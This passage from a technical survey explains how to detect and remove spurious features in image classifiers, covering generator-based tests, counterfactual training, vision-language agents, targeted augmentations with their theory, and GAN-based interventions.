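In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) test features directly with DETECT, a system that uses StyleGAN. This generator has thousands of internal channels, many of which control a single visible property such as eyebrow height or lighting. DETECT generates a picture, passes it to the classifier and computes gradients to find the channels that affect the output most. It then changes these one at a time, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence. A channel counts as influential if the change lowers the score for the correct class by more than 40%.

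An influential channel may control an attribute that should affect the score. To check this, DETECT gives a vision-language model the original picture, the altered one and a map of the difference, and uses it to determine whether the relevant attribute has changed. DETECT takes a majority vote over several pictures and labels a channel spurious if it moves the score without changing the relevant attribute.

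Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that recognise glasses in CelebA photographs, a fully trained ResNet-50 (99.70% test accuracy) and a vision transformer with frozen lower layers (99.17%). Of the ResNet's influential channels, 68 were relevant and 36 spurious, a relevant share of 0.65. The transformer had 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels, a share of 0.41, although it was the model with a reputation for robustness. The ResNet's spurious channels involved details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while the transformer's involved lighting, exposure and face width. Test accuracy did not reveal these differences.

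They also tried SpRAy, an older method that clusters heat maps to find suspicious patterns. The maps kept highlighting the area around the glasses, and nobody could tell from them whether the network was using the glasses or the eyebrows.

DETECT needs a good generator for the type of image, and it can only find features that the generator can vary. The generator's channels are not perfectly separate, so a change to the eyebrows may slightly alter the glasses. The vision-language model's judgements could also be wrong. Chen and colleagues chose the model by comparing seven candidates with human annotators (69 people answered 1,069 questions), and the candidates were worse at judging relevance than at relabelling altered pictures. Retraining the ResNet's last layer on a mixture of original and generated pictures raised accuracy on held-out generated pictures from 93.5% to 100%. This shows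 that the ResNet learned to handle DETECT's own edits, but it does not test the ResNet on photographs from a new environment.

### Counterfactual explanations and a teacher

A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered version of a picture that changes the classifier's answer while changing as little else as possible. If the easiest way to turn "not smiling" into "smiling" is to fade a copyright tag in the corner, the classifier is using the tag. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, build a training loop on this idea and call it Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD):

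1. For each training picture, a diffusion model produces a counterfactual aimed at another class.
2. A "teacher" compares the two pictures and decides whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it has not, the counterfactual joins the training set with the original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the loop starts again.

The teacher doesn't have to know the spurious feature in advance or understand neural networks. A pathologist, for example, only has to say whether the altered cell is still the same type. CFKD records the share of counterfactuals on validation images that the teacher accepts, called *feedback accuracy*, and uses it to choose the final model. Ordinary validation accuracy is unreliable for this choice because the validation images usually contain the same spurious correlation.

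A dataset of rat ovary images shows why heat maps are not enough to identify a confounded feature. The task is to distinguish "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Of the 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so a rule that uses only size is right on 82%. A heat map would highlight the follicle whether the network used its size or its cells. Counterfactuals for the original network changed the follicle's size, while those generated after CFKD changed the cells.

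The next table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and spurious feature, a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy. The "Square" task is to identify the brightness of a small square on a correlated background. The spurious feature is the copyright tag in "Smiling" and gender in "Blond". Camelyon17 is a cancer detection task in which hospitals differ in scanners and staining. DFR is Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining method, and RR-ClArC penalises a network for using a spurious feature that someone has already identified.

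| | Square | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| DFR | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Bender and colleagues argue that this comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage, because the rival methods received perfect labels for the spurious feature. But the teacher in most of these experiments was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. Someone who had such data could use the oracle as the classifier. A human taught the model only in a smaller test on the Square images, where one round of feedback also improved it. In the same test, a teacher that answered at random left the classifier at chance accuracy, so the gains come from the teacher's verdicts and not just from more pictures.

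The results also depend heavily on the tool that makes the counterfactuals. With SCE, the tool CFKD normally uses, accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. Three older tools left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. If the tool cannot change the spurious feature in an image, the teacher never sees that change.

### Faster counterfactuals with fewer verdicts

SCE makes about one counterfactual every 50 seconds, and a person has to judge each one. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, address both problems with a successor called DiDAE. A large pretrained network, such as CLIP for faces, turns the picture into a list of numbers z. DiDAE splits the space of these lists into directions v_k, each ideally standing for one visible property. If a linear classifier with weights w gives the picture the score w·z, DiDAE moves along one direction until the score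 changes sign:

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w^\top z' = -\,w^\top z$$

A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image. Each direction gives its own counterfactual, so the user sees several ways to change the classifier's prediction. For other classifiers, DiDAE first fits a linear approximation.

The directions belong to the pretrained network, not the classifier, so a person can judge each direction once and reuse that judgment. With N directions, M classifiers and K counterfactuals per direction, this reduces the number of judgments from N·M·K to N. For example, 20 directions, five classifiers and 100 counterfactuals per direction would require 20 judgments instead of the 10,000 required by CFKD. DiDAE also generates about 64 counterfactuals per second on the Square images and 12 on faces.

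There are two ways to find the directions. Singular value decomposition finds those along which the data vary most. It requires no labels, but a person then has to work out what each direction means. The Procrustes method rotates the space to match attributes that someone has already labelled. It gives cleaner directions and allows automatic verdicts, but it will not reveal a feature that nobody has labelled.

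DiDAE raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 91.9% on Square and from 74.3% to 78.3% on Blond. SCE still made better counterfactuals for networks trained from scratch. On Blond, 92% of SCE's counterfactuals changed the network's answer through a real change in content, compared with 42% of DiDAE's. The Square result is weak evidence that DiDAE can find confounded features, because the pretrained network had learned to output the dataset's four true factors, including background brightness. Blond, the face experiment, is more realistic, and the gain there was only four points.

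### Candidates from vision-language models

All these methods get their candidate features from a generator or from the classifier's own behaviour. Vision-language models can instead propose candidates in words. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA that proposes a feature, generates or edits pictures to test it, and reads the classifier's scores. When it has an answer, it makes new pictures with and without the feature. If the scores for the two sets do not differ as expected, it starts another round. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

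SAIA was tested on 130 classifiers built with planted dependencies, so the right answers were known in advance. One was a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. A language model then compared SAIA's description and a rival method's with the true one, and chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. This comparison ranks the methods but does not measure how often SAIA is right.

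A smaller test with ten further classifiers comes closer to measuring how often SAIA finds the right features. Each classifier depended on two features. For the five that needed both (a wooden bench on a beach, for example), SAIA found both in 80% of cases. For the five where either was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. An otherwise similar agent without the checking rounds never found both. The percentages are rough because there were so few classifiers of each kind. The 20% result is still worrying, since a photograph can easily contain several confounded features that each point to the same label.

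SAIA also did worse when the planted dependency ran against stereotype, as with an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men, and its developers suspect confirmation bias in the underlying model. On real networks, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, use captions to study models that rank images by how well they match a text query. One model captions every image, a language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and a clustering step merges synonyms. SPELUNKA then compares how often each item e appears among the k top-ranked images and among all of them:

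$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

For example, when the query was "good" and the images were faces, one model ranked smiling people too high. Errors in the captions need not matter much. Suppose the captioner mentions an item in a share α of the images that contain it and a share β of those that don't. The expected difference between the two sets in how often captions mention the item is then (α − β) times the true difference in how often it appears, so the sign is correct whenever α is larger than β. This assumes that the error rates are the same in both sets, which would be false if a duck in the image made the captioner more likely to mention water.

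Of 15 associations found in one face dataset, 14 had the same sign in a second dataset. The items also predicted which images would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUROC of 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen top image scores higher than a randomly chosen other one, so guessing gives 0.5.) These results suggest that the associations are real but don't show that they are spurious, a judgement Parent and colleagues leave to people. On Waterbirds, SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" without labels. It can therefore name the backgrounds, but frequent mentions alone do not prove that a background correlates with the type of bird.

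Other researchers look for candidates inside the network. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers annotated about 6,600 internal features of three networks by hand, then used such features to remove spurious correlations from ImageNet classifiers. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by looking for concepts that a network uses for a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased environment. It gives examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird".

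### Labels and human effort

None of these methods strictly requires labels for the spurious feature, but each needs something else.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance measurement | Class labels, a generator for those classes | Choosing directions and step sizes |
| SCGS | Class labels, misclassified training images | None per image |
| DETECT | A StyleGAN for the type of image | Stating the relevant attribute, checking the automatic judge |
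| CFKD | Class labels, a diffusion model | One verdict per counterfactual |
| DiDAE | A pretrained network, a matching diffusion model | One verdict per direction, or attribute labels |
| SAIA | A classifier and a target class | Deciding whether the reported feature is harmful |
| SPELUNKA | A set of images and a query | Deciding which associations are spurious |

The automatic methods save the most work in generating and testing candidate features. Someone still has to decide whether each feature belongs to the class, and using a vision-language model for this decision introduces the model's biases.

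### How a missed feature shows up later

Suppose that in the coast and forest example, the light on the bird is also bluer in every coast picture. An engineer notices the background, repaints it as coast or forest at random and retrains, but misses the light. The light still predicts the label correctly in 95% of the pictures, while the bird's shape does so in only 90%. ERM therefore switches from relying on the background to relying on the light.

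If the engineer repaints the test pictures in the same way, the model is about 95% accurate for both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. But it misclassifies all 100 of the original exceptions, such as waterbirds photographed in the forest, because they have forest light as well as forest backgrounds. A model that does well on edited exceptions and badly on real ones is probably relying on another clue, although poor edits could cause the same gap. If there are no real exceptions, the failure may not appear until the model is used on pictures from a new place.

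Standard benchmarks can also fail to reveal a missed feature. The Blond task divides people by hair colour and gender, so its group accuracies only measure reliance on gender. When Bender and colleagues generated counterfactuals for the original classifier, the first change was to add or remove makeup. A researcher who balanced the four official groups and stopped there might never learn that makeup mattered. Running the search again on the retrained model can catch this, since a feature that was too weak to notice the first time may now be the strongest remaining cue.

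## Choosing which features to randomise and which to keep

Changing every confounded feature is rarely the best policy, because some will still be useful in new environments and others are hard to change without damaging the object. Ilse and colleagues choose what to change automatically, by measuring how well each possible change conceals which environment an image came from. Targeted augmentation, a later approach, relies on a subject expert to distinguish correlations produced by data collection from those that will last.

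### Select Data Augmentation

An *augmentation* is a random alteration, such as a rotation or a colour shift, that a training program makes to images while keeping their labels. For Ilse and colleagues, each one has to meet the equivariance condition: altering the finished image must give the same result as changing an environment feature before the image was formed. For an alteration g such as a rotation or a hue shift, with f, h_d (caused by the environment) and h_y (caused by the label) as before, this means

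$$g\cdot f(h_d, h_y) = f(g\cdot h_d,\; g\cdot h_y) = f(g\cdot h_d,\; h_y)$$

The left-hand equality holds if rotating the contents of a scene rotates its image. The right-hand equality holds only if g leaves h_y unchanged. A hue shift, for example, changes h_y for two bird species that differ mainly in plumage colour.

The change also has to be random. Giving every image the same value instead, for instance by converting all microscope slides to one standard stain colour, requires an estimate of each slide's original colour. Ilse and colleagues cite a comparison on slides from nine laboratories in which random colour changes worked better than standardising.

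Their algorithm, Select Data Augmentation (SDA), starts from ten candidates: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scale, shear, and vertical and horizontal flips.

1. Divide the images from all the training environments into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each candidate, train a network to predict the *environment* while applying that augmentation to its training images, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
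3. Average over five runs and pick the augmentation with the lowest accuracy, plus any others within its standard error.

An augmentation that randomises h_d should leave fewer traces of the environment in the image. ERM then trains the actual classifier with the chosen augmentations. The table gives average accuracy in percent on environments left out of training.

| | Selected | ERM | SDA | All ten at once |
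|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | rotation | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Coloured digits | hue, translation | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

The biggest gains came in the environments least like the training data. The digits are rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, and each test uses the angle left out of training. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 96.1% at 0° and from 79.6% to 95.9% at 90°, but by no more than 2.5 points at 30° and 60°. On PACS, it rose from 54.1% to 72.2% for sketches and by less than a point for photographs. On the coloured digits, two rival methods that penalise differences between environments reached 66.9% and 68.7%, although researchers had tuned their settings on images from the test environment.

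Using all ten augmentations was worse than using none on two of the three datasets. Ilse and colleagues think some combinations destroy features that the label causes. Cho and Chunara (2025) give a related explanation in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*: randomly chosen augmentations can collide and distort what the network has learned, much as a network forgets an old task while learning a new one. SDA would miss such a collision because it tests each augmentation separately and then applies all the selected ones together.

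### Why the environment score is a weak guide

The rotated digits were the only dataset on which one augmentation was clearly the best candidate under SDA. The network identified the environment 64.7% of the time with rotation, compared with 88.8% for the next-best candidate, a vertical flip.

The two training environments for the coloured digits are hard to tell apart because they contain the same digits in the same two colours and differ only in how often colour and label agree. By design, colour matches the digit's shape class in 65% of pictures in one environment and 70% in the other, so even the best possible environment classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. All ten candidates scored between 50.0% and 50.4%. Hue, the correct choice, beat rotation by less than 0.002 percentage points, so luck may have played a part.

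On PACS, the scores ranged from 96.0% to 97.0%. Rotation, which drastically reduces accuracy on this dataset, missed selection by about 0.13 points.

With the selected colour changes on PACS, a network could still identify the environment 96% of the time, so the changes can't have helped by hiding it. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, offer a plausible explanation, that augmentation makes a spurious feature harder to learn. They planted a spurious feature in images and moved it by up to two pixels at random in each pass through the data, leaving all other pixels alone. Test performance improved significantly even though the feature was still there. An incomplete intervention can therefore be worth making, and the environment score is a poor guide to how much it will help.

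A worse problem is that SDA favours augmentations that destroy the image's content. An augmentation that turned every image black would reduce the environment network to guessing, and SDA would select it. Ilse and colleagues prevent this by manually limiting each augmentation so that it can't, for example, push the whole picture out of the frame. Within those limits, the score still tends to favour stronger changes. When they compared ranges of rotation, the environment score fell from 92.6% for turns of up to 15° to 51.7% for the full circle, which happened to be the right range for those digits.

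Partial destruction is harder to notice because, in confounded data, the object itself helps predict the environment. In the invented coast and forest pictures, even if an augmentation randomised the background perfectly, a network could still name the place about 86% of the time from the shape of the bird, because most coast birds are waterbirds. A cruder augmentation that also scrambles the bird would lower this accuracy, so SDA would select it. The stronger the confounding, the larger the bias towards the cruder augmentation. An engineer can guard against this by also checking how well a classifier predicts the *label* in an environment left out of training.

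### Features that vary by environment but should stay

Hiding the environment can be a mistake even when the object survives intact. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, show this with camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Each camera has nearly the same background in every picture. Some of that background is accidental, such as whether there are two trees or three. It also shows whether the camera stands in a Kenyan savanna or a Guatemalan forest, which says a lot about what animals to expect. They sort features by whether they vary between environments and whether they help predict the label across all environments:

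| | Similar in every environment | Varies by environment |
|---|---|---|
| Helps predict the label everywhere | the animal (x_obj) | habitat (x_d:robust) |
| Does not | the direction the animal faces (x_noise) | the particular trees (x_d:spu) |

Habitat doesn't fit the usual division into core and spurious features. It isn't a core feature, because living in a savanna doesn't make an animal an elephant. Like a confounded feature, it is correlated with species because both depend on location. But the correlation also holds at cameras the model has never seen, so habitat isn't spurious either. It can even be necessary for identifying the species, because many of the animals are blurred, distant or half hidden.

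Generic augmentations such as flips change only x_noise. Augmentations that aim for complete invariance change everything that varies by environment. A *targeted augmentation* changes x_d:spu and leaves the other three features unchanged.

Whether to keep habitat depends on where the model will be used. Gao and colleagues want good average performance on new environments similar to the training ones. Much of the causal literature focuses instead on performance in the worst case, such as an elephant in a Guatemalan forest. That case hardly ever arises with wild animals, but it would come up constantly in zoo photographs, so a classifier for those should be trained with habitat randomised along with the trees.

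### What the theorems say

Gao and colleagues prove their main results for a linear model. Each environment has p_dom hidden attributes, made up of p_robust robust attributes that matter for the prediction (such as habitat) and p_spu that don't (such as the trees). All of them vary between environments with variance τ². Each image shows them with noise of variance σ², and γ² = τ²/σ². The target depends on the object and on the robust attributes, which have weights β_robust.

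Across all possible environments, the trees are unrelated to the habitat. But a training set has only D environments, and in each one the same trees always appear with the same habitat. A model can learn to recognise a camera by its trees and infer the habitat from the camera. More pictures from the same cameras would not help, so the proofs allow unlimited pictures per environment and limit only the number of environments.

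The theorems concern *excess risk*, the expected squared error in new environments minus that of the best possible linear model. All three contain the factor

$$K = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

**Theorem 1.** Without augmentation, if D < p_dom,

$$\text{excess risk} \;\geq\; K\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

In the proof, D environments cover at most D of the p_dom directions in which environments can differ. The model learns nothing about the remaining directions and gives them zero weight, which on average loses a share 1 − D/p_dom of the robust signal. Generic augmentation has the same bound because flipping images adds no environments.

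**Theorem 2.** With targeted augmentation, if γ² > 1, 0 < r < 1 and D > 2(p_robust + 2) log(4D·p_robust)/(1 − r)²,

$$\text{excess risk} \;\leq\; K\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4D\,p_{\text{robust}})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

Once the trees are random, the model stops using them, and the D environments only have to cover the p_robust directions that matter. (The constant r can be any value that meets the condition.)

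**Theorem 4.** If the augmentation randomises every feature that varies by environment, the excess risk is exactly K for any D. The model can no longer use habitat, so adding environments does not reduce the excess risk.

Take 5 robust and 500 spurious dimensions, 200 environments, γ² = 10 and r = 0.2. In units of K:

- With no augmentation, the excess risk is at least 1 − 200/505 = 0.60.
- With targeted augmentation, Theorem 2 requires more than about 181 environments, and 200 is enough. The bound is 1/200 + (2 × 7 × log 4000)/(200 × 3²) = 0.005 + 0.065, or about 0.07.
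- With everything randomised, it is 1.00.

The 0.60 is a lower bound, but the exact expression in the proof never exceeds 1, so randomising everything is the worst of the three policies here. K is also large, at ten times the error that even the best model makes because its observations of the robust attributes are noisy.

Randomising only some of the spurious features still helps in this model. If 250 of the 500 spurious dimensions are randomised, Theorem 1 applies to the 255 dimensions that are not, and the floor drops from 0.60 to 1 − 200/255 = 0.22.

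Gao and colleagues also ran simulations with these dimensions and this variance ratio. With 100,000 examples, the results followed the theory. With 5,000, generic augmentation helped too, by keeping the model from memorising individual examples, and randomising everything beat no augmentation when there were few environments. Real datasets may be closer to the 5,000-example case.

### Cameras, hospitals and microphones

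Gao and colleagues then designed a targeted augmentation for each of three real datasets.

iWildCam has pictures from 243 training cameras and 182 classes. The augmentation cuts out the animal along an automatically generated outline and pastes it onto an empty frame from a camera that has recorded the same species. This changes the trees but roughly keeps the habitat.

In Camelyon17, the slides from the three training hospitals differ in staining and in the mix of cancer stages, and the stage affects how the tumour cells look. The augmentation converts each image into the colour space of the two stains, randomly scales and shifts the values, and converts the image back, which leaves the shape of the cells unchanged.

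BirdCalls consists of sound recordings turned into images called spectrograms. The augmentation pastes each call onto background noise from the same region and varies the colours to imitate different microphone settings.

The next table shows results in new environments. Macro F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into one score per species, then averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. "Habitat randomised" means pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera or region.

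| | No augmentation | Best rival | Habitat randomised | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls (macro F1) | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 65.2 | 75.3 | – | 90.5 |

Discarding habitat cost 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls, so keeping it was right. But randomising everything still did better than no augmentation, the opposite of what the theorems predict. On iWildCam, 4.5 of the 6.3 points gained came from changing the background at all. If an engineer can't tell whether a background feature is robust, these two datasets suggest that randomising it is the smaller risk. (PACS is a warning against making that a general rule.)

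Gao and colleagues tested whether choosing backgrounds by species preserves habitat by pasting animals only onto backgrounds from the same country, using the rough coordinates available for about half of the locations. The score was 36.7, practically the same as the 36.5 from choosing by species, which supports their view that habitat is preserved.

The method has a gap when only one training camera has recorded a species, because the augmentation can then only paste that animal onto other frames from the same camera. The trees still predict the species perfectly, and macro F1 gives such rare species as much weight as common ones.

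Methods that force the network's internal representation to be alike in all environments did badly. On Camelyon17, three of them scored between 62.3% and 64.5%, slightly below no augmentation. Ilse and colleagues prove that if label proportions differ between environments, as species proportions do between cameras, a representation with the same distribution everywhere must lead to errors in at least some of them. Camelyon17 has balanced labels in every hospital, so the low scores there are more likely due to lost information about cancer stage.

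### Smaller gains with pretrained models

Gao and colleagues repeated two of the tests with CLIP ViT-L/14, a much larger network pretrained on images and text. Targeted augmentation during fine-tuning raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 96.0% to 97.1% and macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. In the earlier tests, the smaller networks gained 25.3 and 6.3 points. The one used for Camelyon17 started from random weights, which left a lot of room for improvement.

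Pretraining doesn't replace targeted augmentation everywhere. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) pretrained networks on unlabelled images that included the target environments. On Camelyon17, ordinary fine-tuning then reached 91.4%, compared with 65.2% for training from scratch. This was about as good as stain changes alone. On iWildCam, pretraining raised macro F1 only from 30.4 to 31.2. Combining pretraining with targeted augmentation beat the best published results at the time by 1.1 points on Camelyon17 and 0.9 on iWildCam.

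Qu and Xie also give a general way to design the augmentation, which is to find a property whose distribution differs between the training and target data, then alter the training examples until the distributions match. One of their tasks is to classify astronomical objects. Experts have labelled mostly bright, nearby ones, so the augmentation simulates how each labelled object would look from further away.

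### Mixing images in frequency space

Cutting out animals requires their outlines, and changing stains requires some knowledge of staining. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Frequency-Pixel Connect, a method intended to need neither. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with an *amplitude* (how strong it is) and a *phase* (where its crests fall). Phase carries most of the information about outlines, and amplitude carries more of the overall colour, contrast and texture.

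The method takes an image x₁ and a second image x₂ from another environment. Within a randomly chosen square of the spectrum it mixes the amplitudes A, keeping the phase of x₁:

$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,A(x_1) + \lambda\,A(x_2)$$

Converting back gives an image x̂_f with the outlines of x₁ and some of the look of x₂. Because this can cause blurring and artefacts, the method also blends the two original images pixel by pixel and combines the results:

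$$\hat x = (1-\lambda_2)\,\hat x_f + \lambda_2\big[(1-\lambda_1)\,x_1 + \lambda_1 x_2\big]$$

All the networks in the next table started from pretrained weights, and the figures are again for new environments. Galaxy10 is a set of galaxy images from two telescopes.

| | No mixing | Pixels only | Frequencies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 31.2 | 29.1 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 91.4 | 69.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
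| BirdCalls (macro F1) | 30.1 | 32.4 | 35.1 | 38.3 |
| Galaxy10 (accuracy) | 49.5 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

Frequency mixing helps on all four datasets. Pixel blending alone hurts performance on two of them, severely on Camelyon17, but adds some benefit when combined with frequency mixing. On iWildCam, Gao and colleagues' copy-and-paste method scored 36.5 without the extra pretraining, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' description of their results as better than hand-designed augmentations. For Galaxy10, the second image came from the unlabelled test set, so training included images from the new telescope. The method also needs suitable values of λ₁ and λ₂, because its performance in new environments varies noticeably with them.

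*D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a successor by the same group, sets the mixing strength separately for each frequency. It computes how sensitive the classifier's loss is to each frequency's amplitude and mixes the most sensitive frequencies most. It beat other generic methods by 5.3 points on average over the same four datasets and by 1.9 on three standard benchmarks, including PACS. The method assumes that a frequency the model relies on heavily is probably one it shouldn't rely on, but sensitivity only shows what the model uses, not whether it should. If a network has correctly learned to identify an animal by the texture of its coat, D-GAP will disturb that texture most.

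Both methods assume that the spurious part of an image is mostly in its amplitudes. That is reasonable for differences caused by stains or camera sensors, but not when the classes themselves differ mainly in texture or colour.

### Measuring label and environment together

Qu and Xie, like the frequency-mixing group, use a diagnostic called *connectivity*, which avoids SDA's main flaw. It takes two groups of images, each with one class and one environment, and trains a network to tell them apart. The more alike the groups look, the higher the network's error rate. Let α be the average error when the class is the same but the environment differs, and γ (unrelated to the variance ratio above) the error when both differ. A good augmentation makes α much larger than γ, because elephants from two cameras start to look alike while elephants and deer do not. Blacking out every image would make both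 errors 50%, so the ratio of α to γ would be only 1.

The ratio α/γ tracks performance quite well on iWildCam, where Wang and colleagues measured 0.33 without augmentation, 1.72 with the generic package RandAugment, 4.03 with copy-and-paste and 4.16 with their own method. It does not track performance on Camelyon17, where it was 7.50 without augmentation, 7.25 with stain changes and 1.59 with RandAugment, although both augmentations greatly improve accuracy at new hospitals. Without augmentation and with stain changes, γ was only 0.002 to 0.004, so small measurement errors change the ratio a lot. Connectivity is a useful warning sign that an augmentation destroys too much, but it can't replace testing the classifier itself.

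### A decision rule for one feature

These results suggest going through the list one feature at a time:

1. *Would changing the feature change the correct label?* If an annotator would label the altered picture differently, keep the feature.
2. *Is its link with the label likely to hold where the model will be used?* Look for a reason, such as where elephants live, and check that the link has the same direction in each training environment. If both support it, keep the feature. If the link comes from how someone collected the data, as with stain colour, randomise it.
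3. *Is it a mixture?* A background contains both habitat and particular trees. Randomise it within groups that share the useful part, for example among cameras in the same country.
4. *Can the available tool change this feature and leave the core features alone?* If not, use a narrower range or another tool. With a generator, how far to push the change is a problem of its own.
5. *Does it help?* Train with and without the change, and compare label accuracy in an environment that played no part in training and will not serve as the final test. Keep the change only if accuracy rises.
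6. *Does it still help alongside the others?* Repeat the comparison after adding each new change, because augmentations that are harmless alone can do damage together.

Step 2 is the most likely to go wrong, since it is a prediction about places nobody has photographed yet. The best check is a few labelled pictures from the target environment, which then can't also be used for the final test. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), which uses augmentations to find and remove non-causal directions in a network's representation, likewise recommends choosing the augmentations on a small labelled sample of the test data.

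For the coast and forest birds, an engineer following step 2 should keep the background if the model will only sort new pictures from the same two places. Otherwise, the engineer should randomise both the background and the blue coastal light.

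## Steering a generative adversarial network to make the interventions

Flips, colour shifts and pasted backgrounds cannot show an object from a new angle. An image generator that has learned to draw the object can, and around 2020 the best generators were *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called noise, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. A *conditional* GAN also receives a class label y, so that G(z, y) is a picture of class y and the noise determines the rest, such as pose and background. BigGAN is a conditional GAN for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

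### GenInt step by step

GenInt (short for "generative interventions") is the training method that Mao and colleagues published at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2021, together with the causal graph and the nuisance measurement described earlier. It makes its interventions in five steps:

1. Fix the class, for instance "ladle", and draw random noise.
2. Find the directions in one of BigGAN's hidden layers along which its pictures vary most.
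3. Move a random distance along one of these directions, by the same rule for every class.
4. Generate the picture again from the shifted values, with the class unchanged.
5. Carry the change over to real photographs by style transfer.

The second step comes from Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*. The noise itself has no useful directions, because it varies equally in all of them. After the first layer of the network it no longer does, and *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, can pick out the important ones. The procedure runs many noise vectors z_j through the first layer, collects the outputs a_j with their mean μ, and finds the principal directions v_k. Each output then has a coordinate x_j^k along each direction. A least-squares fit translates the direction back into the noise:

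$$x_j^k = v_k^\top(a_j-\mu), \qquad u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \big\lVert u\,x_j^k - z_j \big\rVert^2$$

Adding a multiple of u_k to a noise vector moves the picture along component k. A person has to work out what each component does, as with DiDAE's unlabelled directions. In the generators that Härkönen and colleagues studied, the first 20 or so components control viewpoint and layout, and later ones control appearance, background and detail. BigGAN's component 6 zooms in or out for every class they tried.

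Mao and colleagues use the 60 strongest directions. With h as the hidden values, r_j as the chosen direction, σ as the spread along it and μ now as an offset, the shift is

$$h^* = h + \sigma s'\, r_j - \mu, \qquad s' \sim \text{Uniform}(-s,\, s)$$

A regression then recovers the noise that would produce h*, and BigGAN generates the new image from that noise. Mao and colleagues used a theorem about causal effects to help choose the range s and the other settings.

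### Why an equal step is only a partial intervention

The rule in the third step does not make the background independent of the label, even though the rule is the same for every class and the size of the step is therefore independent of the label. BigGAN's noise is already independent of the class before steering, but unsteered samples still reproduce the confounding because the network turns the same noise into different surroundings for different classes. Adding the same random step to every class widens each class's range of backgrounds but leaves the ranges centred on different places.

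Suppose one direction controls how much water is behind a bird, and on some scale every unsteered waterbird picture scores +1 and every landbird picture −1. A random step between −3 and 3 spreads the waterbirds from −2 to 4 and the landbirds from −4 to 2. The best guess from the water alone is now right 67% of the time instead of 100%. With steps of up to 9 it is right 56% of the time, and with steps of up to 1 it is still always right. GenInt is therefore better understood as weakening the arrow from the confounder to the background than as deleting it, and how much it weakens the arrow depends on the size of the steps. (For the reasons given earlier, the nuisance measurement is only weak evidence that steering removes the correlation completely.)

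How far a step can go also varies between classes. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, found directions in another way. They chose a simple edit, such as a zoom of strength α, and searched for the direction w that makes BigGAN imitate it:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z+\alpha w),\ \text{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

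Jahanian and colleagues found a direction in the generator's latent space that turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. Another direction, for brightness, turned erupting volcanoes into dormant ones but only moved the Alps between night and day. They could not rotate a pizza. When they moved further along a direction, the images either stopped changing or became unrealistic. They attribute these limits to the variety in the training photographs, where sports cars come in many colours and fire engines mostly in one.

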